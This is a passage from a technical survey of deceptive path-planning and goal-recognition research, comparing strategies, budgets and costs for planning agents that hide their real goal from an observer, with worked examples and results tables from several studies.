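Masters and Sardina tested the strategies on 50 route-finding problems from two maps in the Moving-AI collection, a standard set of maps taken largely from computer games. Each problem came with a start and a real goal, and they added three more possible goals at random locations. For each problem, they computed a shortest path and one path for each strategy. They cut off every path at the radius and checked whether it was deceptive at six points along the remaining part.

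| Path | Mean cost | Extra cost | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 215.9 | – | 78 | 68 | 40 | 32 | 22 | 12 |
| Through the decoy | 375.2 | 74% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Straight to the target node | 245.2 | 14% | 92 | 88 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 74 |
| Biased search | 245.6 | 14% | 90 | 90 | 72 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Pruned search | 248.7 | 15% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

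The six columns on the right show the percentage of paths that were deceptive at different fractions of the way to the radius. Only pruning and the trip through the decoy kept every path deceptive at every checkpoint.

Most of the 15% that pruning adds comes from the detour to the target node. That detour adds 29.3 units to the average trip, and staying deceptive on the way adds only another 3.5. An agent that is going to the target node anyway has little reason not to prune, apart from the computing time.

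The biased search performs almost the same as the unbiased one. It is ahead at two of the checkpoints and behind at the other four, by at most six percentage points (three paths out of 50). This may be because the biased search penalises places closer to the real goal than to the decoy, while the observer compares how much closer the agent has come to each goal since the start. The two rules agree only when the goals are equally far from the start.

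A quarter of the way to the radius, 68% of the shortest paths were still deceptive, and halfway there 40% were. On many of these trips, the agent could have hidden its goal for a good part of the journey without planning to deceive. The fairest measure of what the 15% achieved is therefore the difference between the two rows, which grows from 22 percentage points at the first checkpoint to 88 at the last.

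The perfect scores for pruning were largely to be expected. The planner removed every place where the observer's formula would put the real goal ahead, and Masters and Sardina then scored the paths with Ramírez and Geffner's method, which ranks goals the same way in almost every case. The observer was also naive, in that it did not consider why an agent would take such a route. Observers who notice detours are harder to fool. The experiment did show how much pruning costs, which nobody could have worked out from the definitions.

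The 15% figure is an uncertain estimate of that cost. Masters and Sardina report only means, which don't show how much a single trip is likely to cost. An average of 15% could come from 50 trips with similar detours, or from 40 trips with no detour and 10 with very long ones. They also tested only one target node per problem. Another target might have been cheaper to reach, so 15% could overestimate the cost of the cheapest path that stays deceptive up to the radius.

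Because the decoys are random, it is hard to say how far the result carries over to other maps. The planner uses whichever of the three decoys gives the smallest radius, and having more decoys makes it more likely that one lies in a useful direction. An agent whose only decoy is on the far side of town from its real goal doesn't have a useful one. It would take little or no detour, as in the last row of the table of angles, and a few such trips would lower the average detour without achieving any deception.

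Masters and Sardina cut the paths off at the radius, so a score of 100% means that the path was deceptive for the whole stretch where deception was possible, which might be nine tenths of the journey or one tenth. They don't give the average radius, so we can't work out the average share of a trip that an agent can hide by travelling 15% farther.

Pruning also took about 700 times as long to compute as planning a path straight to the target node. Masters and Sardina explain that their program checked during the search whether each node was deceptive. Looking up probabilities calculated in advance instead should remove most of the difference.

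A second group, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), reran the four strategies in *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning*, starting with one problem on an 11-by-11 grid that allows diagonal moves. The shortest path had a length of 8.24, the path through the decoy 15.66, and the other three 13.07 each. The pruned path was therefore 59% longer than the shortest, compared with an average of 15% on the game maps. It also exceeded the 41% limit, which holds only for equally distant goals on an open plane. The path that aimed straight for the target node followed the pattern described for the convoy, deceptive at 10% and 99% of the way to the last deceptive point but truthful at 25%, 50% and 75%. The biased and pruned searches were deceptive at every checkpoint with paths of the same length, so on this grid, too, the extra distance came from reaching the target node.

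Xu and colleagues then tested larger maps from the Moving-AI collection, with two to five possible goals and an observer that takes more of the agent's history into account. They scored the observer's guesses with the F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the observer identifies goals more accurately. They divided each path into five stages. On shortest paths the score was above 0.8 from the second stage, so these paths confused this observer much less than the figures of 68% and 40% suggest. Part of the gap arises because Masters and Sardina count a tie as deception and leave out the stretch inside the radius. Of the four strategies, pruning was the most deceptive overall. The path through the decoy was the most deceptive early on but lost its advantage fastest, because the observer revised its guess as soon as the agent left the decoy.

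Xu and colleagues also object to aiming for the last deceptive point at all. They argue that the target node depends on the real goal and only one decoy, and that the agent can't limit how far it will travel. The first objection applies only partly to the pruned search, which compares the real goal with every decoy when it decides which nodes to remove. But the choice of target still depends on a single decoy, and it can be a bad choice.

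Suppose the real goal is 10 km due north across open ground, and there are two decoys. One is 1 km east of the halfway point. Its β is 5 km, and an agent that uses it travels 10.2 km, or 2% extra. The other is 10 km from the start, 59° away from the direction of the real goal. Masters and Sardina's rule selects this second decoy because its β is slightly smaller, at 4.92 km, but using it lengthens the trip to 13.6 km, or 36% extra. The agent travels more than 3 km further to hide its goal until it is 80 metres closer to the goal, and none of the four strategies lets it reject that trade.

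## Deceiving within a limit on time or distance

A deception budget can keep an agent from making a bad trade of this kind. The budget limits how much extra distance or time the agent may use to deceive or, if the agent earns rewards, how much reward it may give up. The planner then searches for the most deceptive route within that limit.

A planner that adds up deception step by step needs a limit, or it would keep the convoy circling near the museum forever. Scoring routes by path completion removes the reason to circle, but the agent still has to decide how close to go to the radius of maximum probability, which depends on how fast the time or distance increases as it approaches.

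### Why the last part costs the most

Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) on open ground, with its real goal at (2, 10) and a decoy at (−2, 10). The shortest path to the real goal is √104, or about 10.2 units. If the agent walks straight up the middle instead, the two goals stay equally far away and equally likely, and its last deceptive point is the place where it turns towards the real goal. If it turns at height h, the whole path has a length of

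h + √(4 + (10 − h)²)

The next table gives path completion at the turn as a share of the optimal cost. The last column gives the extra distance the agent must walk, at that height, to get one unit closer to its goal while staying deceptive.

| Height at the turn | Path length | Extra cost | Path completion | Extra distance per unit closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.20 | 0% | 0% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.5% | 19% | 0.03 |
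| 5 | 10.39 | 1.8% | 47% | 0.08 |
| 8 | 10.83 | 6.2% | 72% | 0.41 |
| 9 | 11.24 | 10.2% | 78% | 1.24 |
| 10 | 12.00 | 17.7% | 80% | no limit |

The last column is the marginal cost of deception. To derive it, let y be the height the agent still has to climb, 10 − h, and let d be its straight-line distance from the real goal, √(4 + y²). A short step up the middle doesn't point straight at the goal, so it brings the agent closer by only y/d of the step's length. Getting one unit closer therefore takes d/y units of walking, compared with one unit for an agent walking directly to the goal. The difference is

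d/y − 1

At the start, d is 10.2 and y is 10, so the agent walks 2% further than on a direct path. At height 8, d is 2.83 and y is 2, so it walks 41% further. At height 10, the goal is directly to one side, and another step up would bring the agent no closer. When y is large, the formula is close to 2/y², so halving the remaining height roughly quadruples the marginal cost.

The agent can therefore achieve most of the deception with much less extra distance. Turning at height 8 instead of 10 gives it 90% of the path completion for 35% of the extra distance. The last two units of height add the other 65% of the extra distance but only eight percentage points of path completion.

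Keeping the goals tied adds little distance at first because they lie in nearly the same direction from the starting point. If they were at (10, 10) and (−10, 10), the marginal cost would be 41% from the first step. On an open four-way grid, it would be zero up to the radius. The curve shows only the extra distance needed to keep the goals tied. An agent that wants the decoy to look likelier has to leave the middle line, which adds more distance.

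### Budgets, weights and discounts

With a hard budget, the agent in this example walks up the middle until it has just enough distance left to reach its goal. It can hide its goal for 33% of the trip with a budget of 1%, 69% with a budget of 5%, and 78% with a budget of 10%. Whoever sets the budget knows in advance how long the trip can be, but not how much deception the agent will achieve.

Instead of a limit, the planner can use a weight, w, and minimise the path length minus w times the path completion. The agent then keeps going up the middle until each further unit of path completion would add w to the path length. If w is 0.1, it turns at a height of about 5.6, which hides its goal for 53% of the trip and makes the trip 2.3% longer.

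The two methods behave differently when the map changes. If the goals are at (6, 10) and (−6, 10), the marginal cost is 17% at the start, so an agent with a weight of 0.1 goes straight to its goal without deceiving the observer. An agent with a 5% budget still uses all of it, but hides only 22% of the trip instead of 69%. A weight keeps the agent from taking a detour that is too long for the deception it gains, while a budget guarantees that the agent arrives on time.

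Some useful routes can also fail to be the best choice under any weight. Suppose that a 4-block detour hides the goal for one more minute and an 8-block detour hides it for three more. If a minute is worth less than 2⅔ blocks to the agent, it takes the direct route, and if a minute is worth more, it takes the 8-block detour. No weight makes it choose the 4-block detour, but an agent with a budget of 5 blocks would take it. This can happen on a real street map, but not on the smooth curve above, because the marginal cost there rises all the way.

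Savas and colleagues use a discount instead. Their planner charges the agent for every step according to how poorly the step deceives, and reduces the charge for places far from the start. For simulation, which they call exaggeration, the charge at a place is

1 + P(real goal) − P(likeliest decoy)

The penalty for visiting a place ranges from 0, when the observer is certain the agent is heading for a decoy, to 2, when the observer is certain it is heading for the real goal. The planner multiplies this penalty by γ raised to the smallest number of steps in which the agent could have reached that place. If γ is 0.8, the penalty ten steps from the start is 11% of its full value.

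On the convoy's map, with the simple observer formula and an alpha of 2, the undiscounted charges add up to 16.1 on the 12-block route and 18.4 on the 16-block route. The longer route deceives better around the museum, but its extra steps add charges, so the planner prefers the shorter one. If γ is 0.8, the totals are 5.2 and 4.8, and the planner prefers the longer route. In a test on a small grid with obstacles, Savas and colleagues found that an agent with no discount had no incentive to go near the decoy, but in one setting with a γ of 0.8, the agent went to the decoy first.

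A discount is harder to set than a budget because γ isn't measured in distance or time. Someone who lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 can expect longer trips, but has to run the planner to find out how much longer.

### A budget for every possible goal

Hard budgets were first used in this field to help the observer. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, asked how long an agent could keep its goal hidden in a given building or network, so that designers could shorten that time. They give each possible goal a budget and assume that an agent may follow any plan to that goal that costs no more than the optimal cost plus the budget. The goal remains hidden as long as the agent's actions so far could also begin a permitted plan for another goal.

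This observer is more cautious than the one that calculates probabilities. It knows the budgets and doesn't name a goal until it has ruled out all the others. The measure is again worst-case distinctiveness, but the agent no longer has to follow optimal paths.

To calculate how long an agent can hide its goal, Keren and colleagues plan for two imaginary agents at once, one for each goal. An action they take together costs slightly less than two separate ones, so the lowest-cost joint plan keeps them together as long as both can still reach their goals within their budgets. A real agent can hide its goal until the point where these two split.

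They also prove that raising a budget never shortens the hidden stretch. Every plan allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one, so any stretch that was ambiguous before is still ambiguous.

On a map where every road costs the same in both directions, the triangle inequality limits what the budgets can achieve. Let a and b be the optimal costs from the start to the two goals, c the cost between the goals, and k and k′ the two budgets. After an ambiguous stretch of length ℓ, the agent must still be able to reach either goal within its budget, so ℓ plus the remaining cost to the first goal is at most a + k, and ℓ plus the remaining cost to the second is at most b + k′. The two remaining costs add up to at least c. Adding the two conditions gives

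ℓ ≤ (a + b − c)/2 + (k + k′)/2

The first term is the most path completion an agent can have at its last deceptive point, which is 6 blocks for the convoy. If agents going to the embassy have a budget of 4 blocks to waste and agents going to the museum have none, the limit rises to 8 blocks, which is how far the convoy drives towards the museum on its 16-block route. In this case, which Keren and colleagues call bounded deception, the agent follows an optimal path to another goal for as long as its budget allows, and each additional block of pretence uses two blocks of budget. If agents going to either goal have a budget of 4 blocks, the limit is 10 blocks.

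In tests on 209 problems from four domains, the hidden stretch grew steadily with the budget, and it was longer when every agent had a budget than when only one did. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) gives averages for a wider range of problems. The next table shows the average number of actions an agent can take before a fully informed observer is certain of its goal, in the seven domains where every action costs 1.

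| Domain | No budget | Budget of 1 | Budget of 2 | Budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grid | 10.1 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Grid with keys | 9.5 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 7.0 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Delivering packages | 0 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Network intrusion | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Depots | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| Campus activities | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

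On the plain grid, budgets of 1 and 3 work no better than budgets of 0 and 2, because an agent that moves in four directions can only waste moves in pairs. A budget of 2 lengthens the hidden stretch by two steps, but an agent could gain the same two steps by walking forward, back and forward again, because the measure counts steps taken rather than progress made. In the last four rows the hidden stretch grows by more than the budget, which walking back and forth can't explain. In package delivery, an efficient agent's first action reveals its goal, but an agent that can waste a single action hides it for 3.5 actions on average.

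A small budget can be just as useful in route-finding when there are barriers. In Keren and colleagues' example of an airport hall, passengers who waste no steps can hide their destination for four steps, and a single barrier cuts this to zero. If passengers may waste two steps, they can hide their destination for six steps with or without the barrier, so the budget adds six steps of concealment when the barrier is in place. The airport then needs three barriers to bring the figure back to zero.

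### Spending a fixed distance

Xu and colleagues built a planner around a hard limit on distance, which they call R. They give every place on the map a deception value that depends on the observer's probabilities there. The value can measure simulation, dissimulation or a weighted mixture of the two. The planner then decides for every road whether the agent should use it. It maximises the sum, over the chosen roads, of

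(1 + deception value) × length

subject to a total length of at most R. Another rule makes the agent leave every place as often as it arrives, except at the start and the goal. Problems of this kind, with many yes-or-no choices and a sum to maximise, are called integer programs, and standard software can solve them.

For simulation, the deception value lies between −1 and 1, so once 1 is added, no road can lower the total and almost every road raises it. The planner can therefore usually increase the total by using up its whole limit, and when R is generous the agent goes round in loops. Xu and colleagues present the loops as useful for an agent with spare time before a rendezvous. Because a list of roads doesn't determine when to take each loop, they wrote a separate procedure to put the chosen roads in order. The published rules also don't seem to prevent the planner from choosing a loop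 that isn't connected to the rest of the route, which no agent could drive.

They first tested the planner on the 11-by-11 grid where the shortest path is 8.24 long and Masters and Sardina's pruned path is 13.07 long. With a limit of 13.07, the simulation and mixed strategies used the full length and were deceptive at every checkpoint, as the pruned path was. The simulation strategy took about 13 times as long to compute. The new method only matched pruning on this problem, but it allows the limit R to be any number, while pruning gives a single path of fixed length.

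The dissimulation path was 11.07 long, 34% longer than the shortest. It was deceptive up to halfway to the last deceptive point, but Xu and colleagues found it truthful at 75% and 99% of the way there. It also contained a loop near the start, where the observer has seen little and an agent can easily keep the goals balanced. One would expect such a loop from a planner that adds up deception along the way, since ambiguity counts as much at the start as near the goal. The loop does not help an agent planning for path completion.

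On larger maps, they limited each of their strategies to the length of the path that goes straight to Masters and Sardina's target node. The simulation strategy deceived the observer better than pruning when there were two possible goals, and about equally well when there were three to five. Dissimulation was better than pruning only with four or five goals. Having more goals helps dissimulation because the observer can confuse more of them. The mixed strategy was better than pruning in every case. These comparisons suggest that, over a given distance, taking all the decoys into account deceives the observer more than aiming at a point chosen from one decoy. But each problem had only one limit, so the results don't show how deception grows as the limit rises.

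Computing time is the main practical obstacle. In a follow-up on 50 problems with large maps, Xu and colleagues needed an average of 43 seconds to plan a simulation path, after spending more than two hours calculating the deception values on the full map. Planning first on a coarser copy of the map saved most of this time but made the paths less deceptive. At 99% of the way to the last deceptive point, 86% of the simulation paths were still deceptive when planned on the full map, compared with 52% when the map was reduced to an eighth of its width and height.

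### Two linear programs

An agent that faces random delays can't fix its route in advance, so Savas and colleagues look for a policy. Each of their variables, x(s, a), is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The agent must be expected to leave each state as often as it enters it, counting the start as one entry, and it must reach its real goal with the highest possible probability. The total charge is the sum of each x(s, a) times the charge in state s. These conditions and the total charge are linear in x, so the problem is a linear program, which is much easier to solve than Xu and colleagues' problem with yes-or-no choices. The planner then divides x(s, a) by the sum of x over all actions in s to get the policy's probability of taking action a in that state.

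The first program finds the lowest possible total charge, but its solution may waste time. For dissimulation, which Savas and colleagues call ambiguity, the charge is zero wherever all goals are equally likely, so an agent on the middle line between two goals could pace up and down any number of times without raising the total. The second program removes this pacing by choosing, from the policies with the minimum total charge, one that minimises the expected number of steps.

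Because of this order of priorities, the second program can't give up any deception to save distance, so it doesn't replace a budget. Where the charge is zero, the first program allows a detour of any length if it brings even the slightest improvement later. Such detours produce the last part of the trade-off curve, where a little more deception adds a lot of distance.

### Half an hour across Manhattan

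Savas and colleagues can add an actual time limit to the same programs, as they show on their Manhattan road network. They include the elapsed time in the state, in steps of half a minute, so a state might be a particular corner after 12.5 minutes. The agent exaggerates towards one decoy as much as it can while keeping at least a 0.8 probability of reaching its real goal within the limit.

With a limit of 30 minutes, the agent takes the shortest route and doesn't try to deceive. With a limit of 40 minutes, it crosses to the other side of the network, appears to head for the decoy, and then turns to its real goal.

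Because the policy depends on both the time elapsed and the agent's location, the agent can cut its feint short if traffic is slow. It also has to reserve part of any limit for possible delays. If travel times followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, for example, the agent would need a route that takes no more than 26.6 minutes on average to arrive within 30 minutes with a probability of 0.8. For a probability of 0.95, the average could be no more than 23.4 minutes. Requiring a higher probability of arriving on time therefore leaves less time for deception under the same limit. This requirement doesn't restrict how late the agent can be on trips that exceed the limit.

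The 40-minute limit is a third longer than the 30-minute one, but Savas and colleagues don't give the average travel times of the two policies, so the feint may add more or less than a third to the trip. With only two limits, it is also impossible to tell whether the feint appears suddenly or grows gradually between 30 and 40 minutes. Deception on real roads may well increase in jumps, since a driver who uses a bridge has to cross all of it.

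### Weights that change along the way

Some planners include deception in the cost of the path. *Leveraging Adversarial Machine Learning Techniques for Deceptive Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Nichols, 2022) presents an earlier example, Adversarial RRT\*, designed for vehicles that can't turn sharply. The planner grows a tree of random drivable paths from the start and keeps reconnecting the branches to lower their cost. The cost of a stretch of path is its length times 1 − αD, where D is a deception score of at most 1 and α (here a weight, not the observer's expected efficiency) is between 0 and 1. If α were larger than 1, a very deceptive stretch could have a negative cost, and the vehicle could keep lowering its total cost by circling there forever.

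The observer in Nichols's tests was a neural network trained on near-optimal paths to choose among five goals. It identified the right goal 46% of the time on near-optimal paths and as little as 10% of the time on deceptive ones, which were within 16% of the optimal length. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the deceptive paths misled the observer.

The planner that Fang and colleagues published in 2026 plans only a few moves ahead. At each step, it lists every possible sequence of those moves and scores each one with a weighted sum of terms for progress to the real goal and for deception. The weights can change during the trip. The planner then picks a sequence at random, with lower-scoring ones more likely, and plans again after moving. With four directions and three moves ahead, there are only 64 sequences to compare, so the agent can replan on the spot if a road closes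 or its goal changes.

In the main tests, on a 375-by-375 grid, a schedule sets the weights. In one version, the agent starts deceiving at step 40, puts all the weight on the decoy for the next 300 steps, then switches abruptly to its real goal. Other versions phase the deception in or out over 100 steps. The schedule limits how long the agent deceives, but the distance this adds still depends on where the decoy is. Each step away from the real goal adds two moves to the trip and other steps add none, so a 300-step feint could add 0 to 600 moves. The planner also has an optional term for a time budget, but Fang and colleagues switched it off in these tests.

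Fang and colleagues compared their planner with Savas and colleagues' linear program on one small grid. After they tuned the weights and reduced the randomness, the agent's paths closely followed the program's route. This is encouraging for a method that plans only three moves ahead, but one tuned example can't show how it would do on a map with long dead ends. They report where the agents went and how directly they headed for the decoy, but not how long the paths were, so their results can't be placed on a trade-off curve or compared with the 15% that pruning added on the game maps.

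Their test with two agents does set a hard limit. The agents share 1,500 units of movement and may use at most 450 of them on moves that don't serve their real goals. If they needed the other 1,050 to reach those goals, they could move 43% more than necessary. The planner rejects any joint move that would exceed the 450-unit allowance or leave the agents too few units to reach their goals. When one agent uses four times as many units as the other for the same movement, the agent that uses fewer makes the larger detour. When both use the same number, the detours are similar.

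Sharing a detour allowance between agents makes sense when hiding each further part of a trip takes more extra distance than the last. For example, two agents might each face the trip to (2, 10) and have a combined allowance of 0.37 units of extra distance. If one agent uses the whole allowance, it hides 63% of its trip and the other hides nothing. If they split it equally, each hides 47%.

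## Planning problems other than route-finding

Plans for stacking blocks or delivering packages also have costs, and an observer can still work out how much closer each action brings the agent to each goal. Extra cost and cost differences therefore mean the same as they do in route-finding. Deception may cost more in these tasks, though. Masters and Sardina's pruned paths were only 15% longer than the shortest ones on average, but such detours are easy on a map because there is a place between the goals to aim for, and turning back from it costs no more than getting there. Other tasks may have no such intermediate point, and undoing an action may cost more than taking it.

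### What to aim for without a map

Price and colleagues propose three kinds of target. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal, such as holding the key to a locked room. An agent can make an observer suspect a decoy goal by achieving that goal's landmarks. A centroid is a state with the lowest average cost to the possible goals, and a minimum covering state has the lowest worst-case cost, meaning the cost of reaching the furthest goal. An agent in either kind of state is well placed for several goals, so an observer can infer little from the state about which one it is pursuing.

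*Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022) gives each goal g a weight w(g) and defines a centroid as a reachable state s that minimises

(1 / number of goals) × sum over all goals of w(g) × optc(s, g)

A planner that gives the real goal a weight of zero looks for a state that suits the decoys only.

Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) on an open four-way grid with three locked rooms. The real goal, at (8, 0), needs a red key. Decoy A, at (0, 6), needs the red key and a blue one, and decoy B, at (4, 8), needs only the blue one. The red key is at (2, 0) and the blue key is at (4, 2). Moving one step or picking up a key costs 1, and unlocking a room with the right keys costs nothing. The optimal plan for the real goal costs 9.

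The next table shows where each plan takes the agent before it heads for its real goal. The last column gives the probability the observer assigns to the real goal at that point, with an alpha of 2 and equal starting probabilities.

| Plan | Turning point | Cost | Extra cost | Probability of real goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red key only | (2, 0) | 9 | 0% | 38% |
| Red key, then blue key | (4, 2) | 14 | 56% | 5% |
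| Minimum covering state, all goals | (4, 3) | 16 | 78% | 2% |
| Centroid, all goals | (4, 6) | 22 | 144% | 0.1% |
| Minimum covering state, decoys only | (3, 6) | 24 | 167% | 0.05% |
| Into decoy A's room | (0, 6) | 30 | 233% | under 0.01% |

Most of the deception comes from fetching the blue key. This adds 5 to the cost and cuts the probability of the real goal from 38% to 5%, because an agent heading for the real goal has no use for that key. The centroid and the covering states also require both keys, since having a key can only lower the remaining cost. The cost of reaching these states can be high, partly because their definitions ignore it.

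The table also shows why leaving out the real goal strengthens the deception. The minimum covering state for all three goals is 7 from both the real goal and decoy A. If the calculation excludes the real goal, the target moves to a state 3 from each decoy and 11 from the real goal. The observer still can't tell which decoy the agent wants, but now has little reason to suspect the real goal. The stronger deception adds another 8 to the cost.

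Leaving out the real goal has a less certain effect on the centroid. With two goals left, every state on a lowest-cost route between them, including the goals themselves, has the same average cost, so the planner chooses among these states arbitrarily. Here it could pick (4, 6) again or decoy A itself.

### Twelve strategies and a baseline

Price and colleagues turned these ideas into twelve strategies. Four of them use landmarks:

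- *Similar* goes all the way to the decoy that shares the most landmarks with the real goal.
- *Shared* achieves only the landmarks that this decoy and the real goal have in common, nearest first, before the rest of the real goal's landmarks.
- *Combined* achieves the shared landmarks, then the ones only the decoy needs, then the ones only the real goal needs.
- *Most common* achieves the real goal's own landmarks, starting with those that the most goals need.

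In Price and colleagues' key-and-lock example, the optimal plan costs 24, and the four strategies cost 48, 30, 36 and 34 respectively. *Shared* and *most common* never fetch a useless key, so their extra cost comes only from collecting useful keys in an inefficient order.

The other eight strategies follow an optimal plan to a centroid or a minimum covering state, then another to the real goal. Each kind of state has four versions. The first uses all the goals, the second uses only the decoys, and the third uses the real goal and the goal closest to the start. The fourth, "max", instead uses a state with the highest average cost to the goals, or one as far as possible from the nearest goal. The baseline, *simulation*, visits the decoy closest to the real goal, then goes to the real goal.

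Price and colleagues tested all thirteen on ten problems in each of three domains, with three possible goals per problem. In grid navigation, the agent fetches keys to enter locked cells. In blocks world, a robot hand stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. In logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages. The next table gives average plan costs, with the extra cost in brackets, and average deception scores.

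| Strategy | Grid | Blocks | Logistics | Score, grid | Score, blocks | Score, logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan | 6.8 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulation | 14.0 (106%) | 17.7 (121%) | 21.3 (55%) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Similar landmarks | 15.6 (129%) | 21.9 (174%) | 22.3 (63%) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Shared landmarks | 6.8 (0%) | 13.0 (63%) | 17.5 (28%) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
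| Combined landmarks | 15.8 (132%) | 25.6 (220%) | 27.9 (104%) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Most common landmarks | 6.8 (0%) | 17.2 (115%) | 17.8 (30%) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Centroid, all goals | 10.8 (59%) | 10.8 (35%) | 16.7 (22%) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Centroid, decoys only | 11.6 (71%) | 12.6 (58%) | 22.9 (67%) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Centroid, real and closest | 6.8 (0%) | 10.4 (30%) | 18.4 (34%) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
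| Centroid, max | 11.2 (65%) | 12.8 (60%) | 15.8 (15%) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Covering, all goals | 11.0 (62%) | 14.6 (83%) | 15.4 (12%) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Covering, decoys only | 10.8 (59%) | 11.2 (40%) | 16.1 (18%) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Covering, real and closest | 8.2 (21%) | 12.0 (50%) | 16.0 (17%) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Covering, max | 11.8 (74%) | 14.4 (80%) | 15.2 (11%) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

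Two goal-recognition programs served as the observer. One, mirroring, uses a planner to measure how well the observed actions fit an efficient plan for each goal. The other adds landmarks to this method. The next table shows the percentage of each plan during which the program failed to rank the real goal first. The figure before the slash is for mirroring alone, and the figure after it is for mirroring with landmarks.

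| Strategy | Grid | Blocks | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan | 72 / 31 | 54 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Simulation | 92 / 83 | 87 / 79 | 90 / 91 |
| Similar landmarks | 88 / 85 | 89 / 79 | 90 / 91 |
| Shared landmarks | 72 / 31 | 61 / 40 | 64 / 40 |
| Combined landmarks | 88 / 84 | 80 / 67 | 81 / 86 |
| Most common landmarks | 72 / 31 | 67 / 37 | 45 / 40 |
| Centroid, all goals | 79 / 69 | 60 / 42 | 48 / 41 |
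| Centroid, decoys only | 85 / 73 | 60 / 57 | 83 / 78 |
| Centroid, real and closest | 72 / 31 | 61 / 32 | 65 / 56 |
| Centroid, max | 80 / 67 | 70 / 50 | 45 / 35 |
| Covering, all goals | 76 / 52 | 60 / 42 | 51 / 44 |
| Covering, decoys only | 79 / 56 | 60 / 47 | 45 / 34 |
| Covering, real and closest | 85 / 75 | 65 / 41 | 69 / 54 |
| Covering, max | 79 / 63 | 72 / 47 | 51 / 44 |

The most deceptive plans went all the way to a decoy. They fooled both programs for most of the plan in every domain, at an extra cost of 55% to 174%. This crude kind of deception costs roughly the same on the game maps, where going through the decoy added 74%. None of the thirteen strategies corresponds to pruning, so the experiment can't show whether deception is possible in these domains at an extra cost of around 15%.

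Some strategies deceived fairly well at a much lower extra cost. On the grid, the covering state between the real goal and the goal closest to the start added only 21% to the plan's cost and fooled the two programs for 85% and 75% of the plan. In logistics, it added 17% and fooled them for 69% and 54%. In blocks world, no plan with an extra cost below 60% improved on the optimal plan by more than ten percentage points against both programs.

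Much of this deception on the grid probably added nothing to the plan's cost. A score of 0.10 suggests that the strategy chose a suboptimal plan in only two of the ten problems. Those two could have raised the average against mirroring with landmarks by at most 20 percentage points, but it rose by 44. The rest of the gain must have come from choosing a different optimal plan. Aiming for the centroid between the same two goals brought no gain on the grid, perhaps because the real goal is one of the tied centroids, and a planner that aims for it follows an optimal plan.

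Price and colleagues found a clear trend for costlier plans to be more deceptive, but there are exceptions. In blocks world and logistics, *combined* cost more than *similar* and was less deceptive against both programs. In logistics, *most common* added 30% to plan cost but was only one percentage point more deceptive against one of the programs.

Leaving out the real goal helped the centroid most in logistics, where the figures rose from 48 and 41 to 83 and 78, while the extra cost rose from 22% to 67%. It made deception slightly worse for covering states in logistics. Because each domain had ten problems and the search for the target states was approximate, small differences between strategies are weak evidence that one is better.

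In logistics, the centroids and covering states have the best deception scores, and Price and colleagues conclude that they performed best there. Against the recognition programs, *simulation* and *similar* did best, so an agent with no limit on plan cost should use one of those two. For plans with hundreds or thousands of actions, Price and colleagues recommend the centroids and covering states, because visiting a decoy would add too much to the plan. But those states take longer to find. Three of the centroid strategies took two minutes or more per logistics problem, while every landmark strategy took less than 1.5 seconds.

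### Actions the agent can undo, and actions it can't

Each action from state n to state n′ adds c + h(n′) − h(n) to the extra cost, where c is the action's cost and h is the optimal cost of reaching the real goal from a given state. If the agent can undo the action at the same cost, h(n′) is at most c + h(n), because the agent can return to n and follow an optimal plan from there. Such an action therefore adds at most 2c.

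Suppose blocks A, B and C are on a table and the real goal is to have A on B. The agent needs two actions, picking up A and stacking it on B. Picking up C first adds two actions, because the agent has to put C down again before it can pick up A, so the plan takes four.

In blocks world, the remaining number of actions almost always changes by exactly one with each action, because the robot's hand alternates between empty and full, just as moves on a grid alternate between the colours of a chessboard. An exception can arise if the agent finishes the word while still holding a spare block. *Simulation* and *similar* scored 0.52 in blocks world, or about 2 units of extra cost per deceptive action, which is close to the 0.50 of every deceptive plan on a grid.

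In logistics the same strategies scored 0.72, or about 1.4 units per deceptive action. An agent that loads the wrong package can leave it in the truck, so the mistake adds 1 unit rather than 2. Optimal plans are also longer in logistics, at 13.7 actions compared with 6.8 and 8 in the other two domains. This is the main reason *Simulation* has a low percentage increase in logistics, where it added 7.6 actions, compared with 7.2 on the grid and 9.7 in blocks world.

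When the agent can undo every action at the same cost, visiting a decoy first never adds more than twice the cost of reaching that decoy from the start, because the agent can undo those actions and start again. Otherwise there is no such limit. Suppose two locked doors stand side by side, and the agent's only key can open either one but breaks after one use. If the agent opens the decoy's door and the nearest spare key is 30 steps away, that one action adds 62 to the cost: 1 for opening the door, 60 for walking there and back, and 1 for picking up the spare. If there is no spare, the agent can't reach its real goal.

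Price and colleagues' three domains mostly involve actions that the agent can reverse or ignore, so their results don't cover actions with lasting effects that block a goal. Such actions also make it riskier to leave out the real goal when choosing a centroid or covering state. If the state takes every goal into account and has a finite cost, the agent can still reach the real goal from there. A planner that chooses a state for the decoys alone has to check this, because the real goal may be unreachable.

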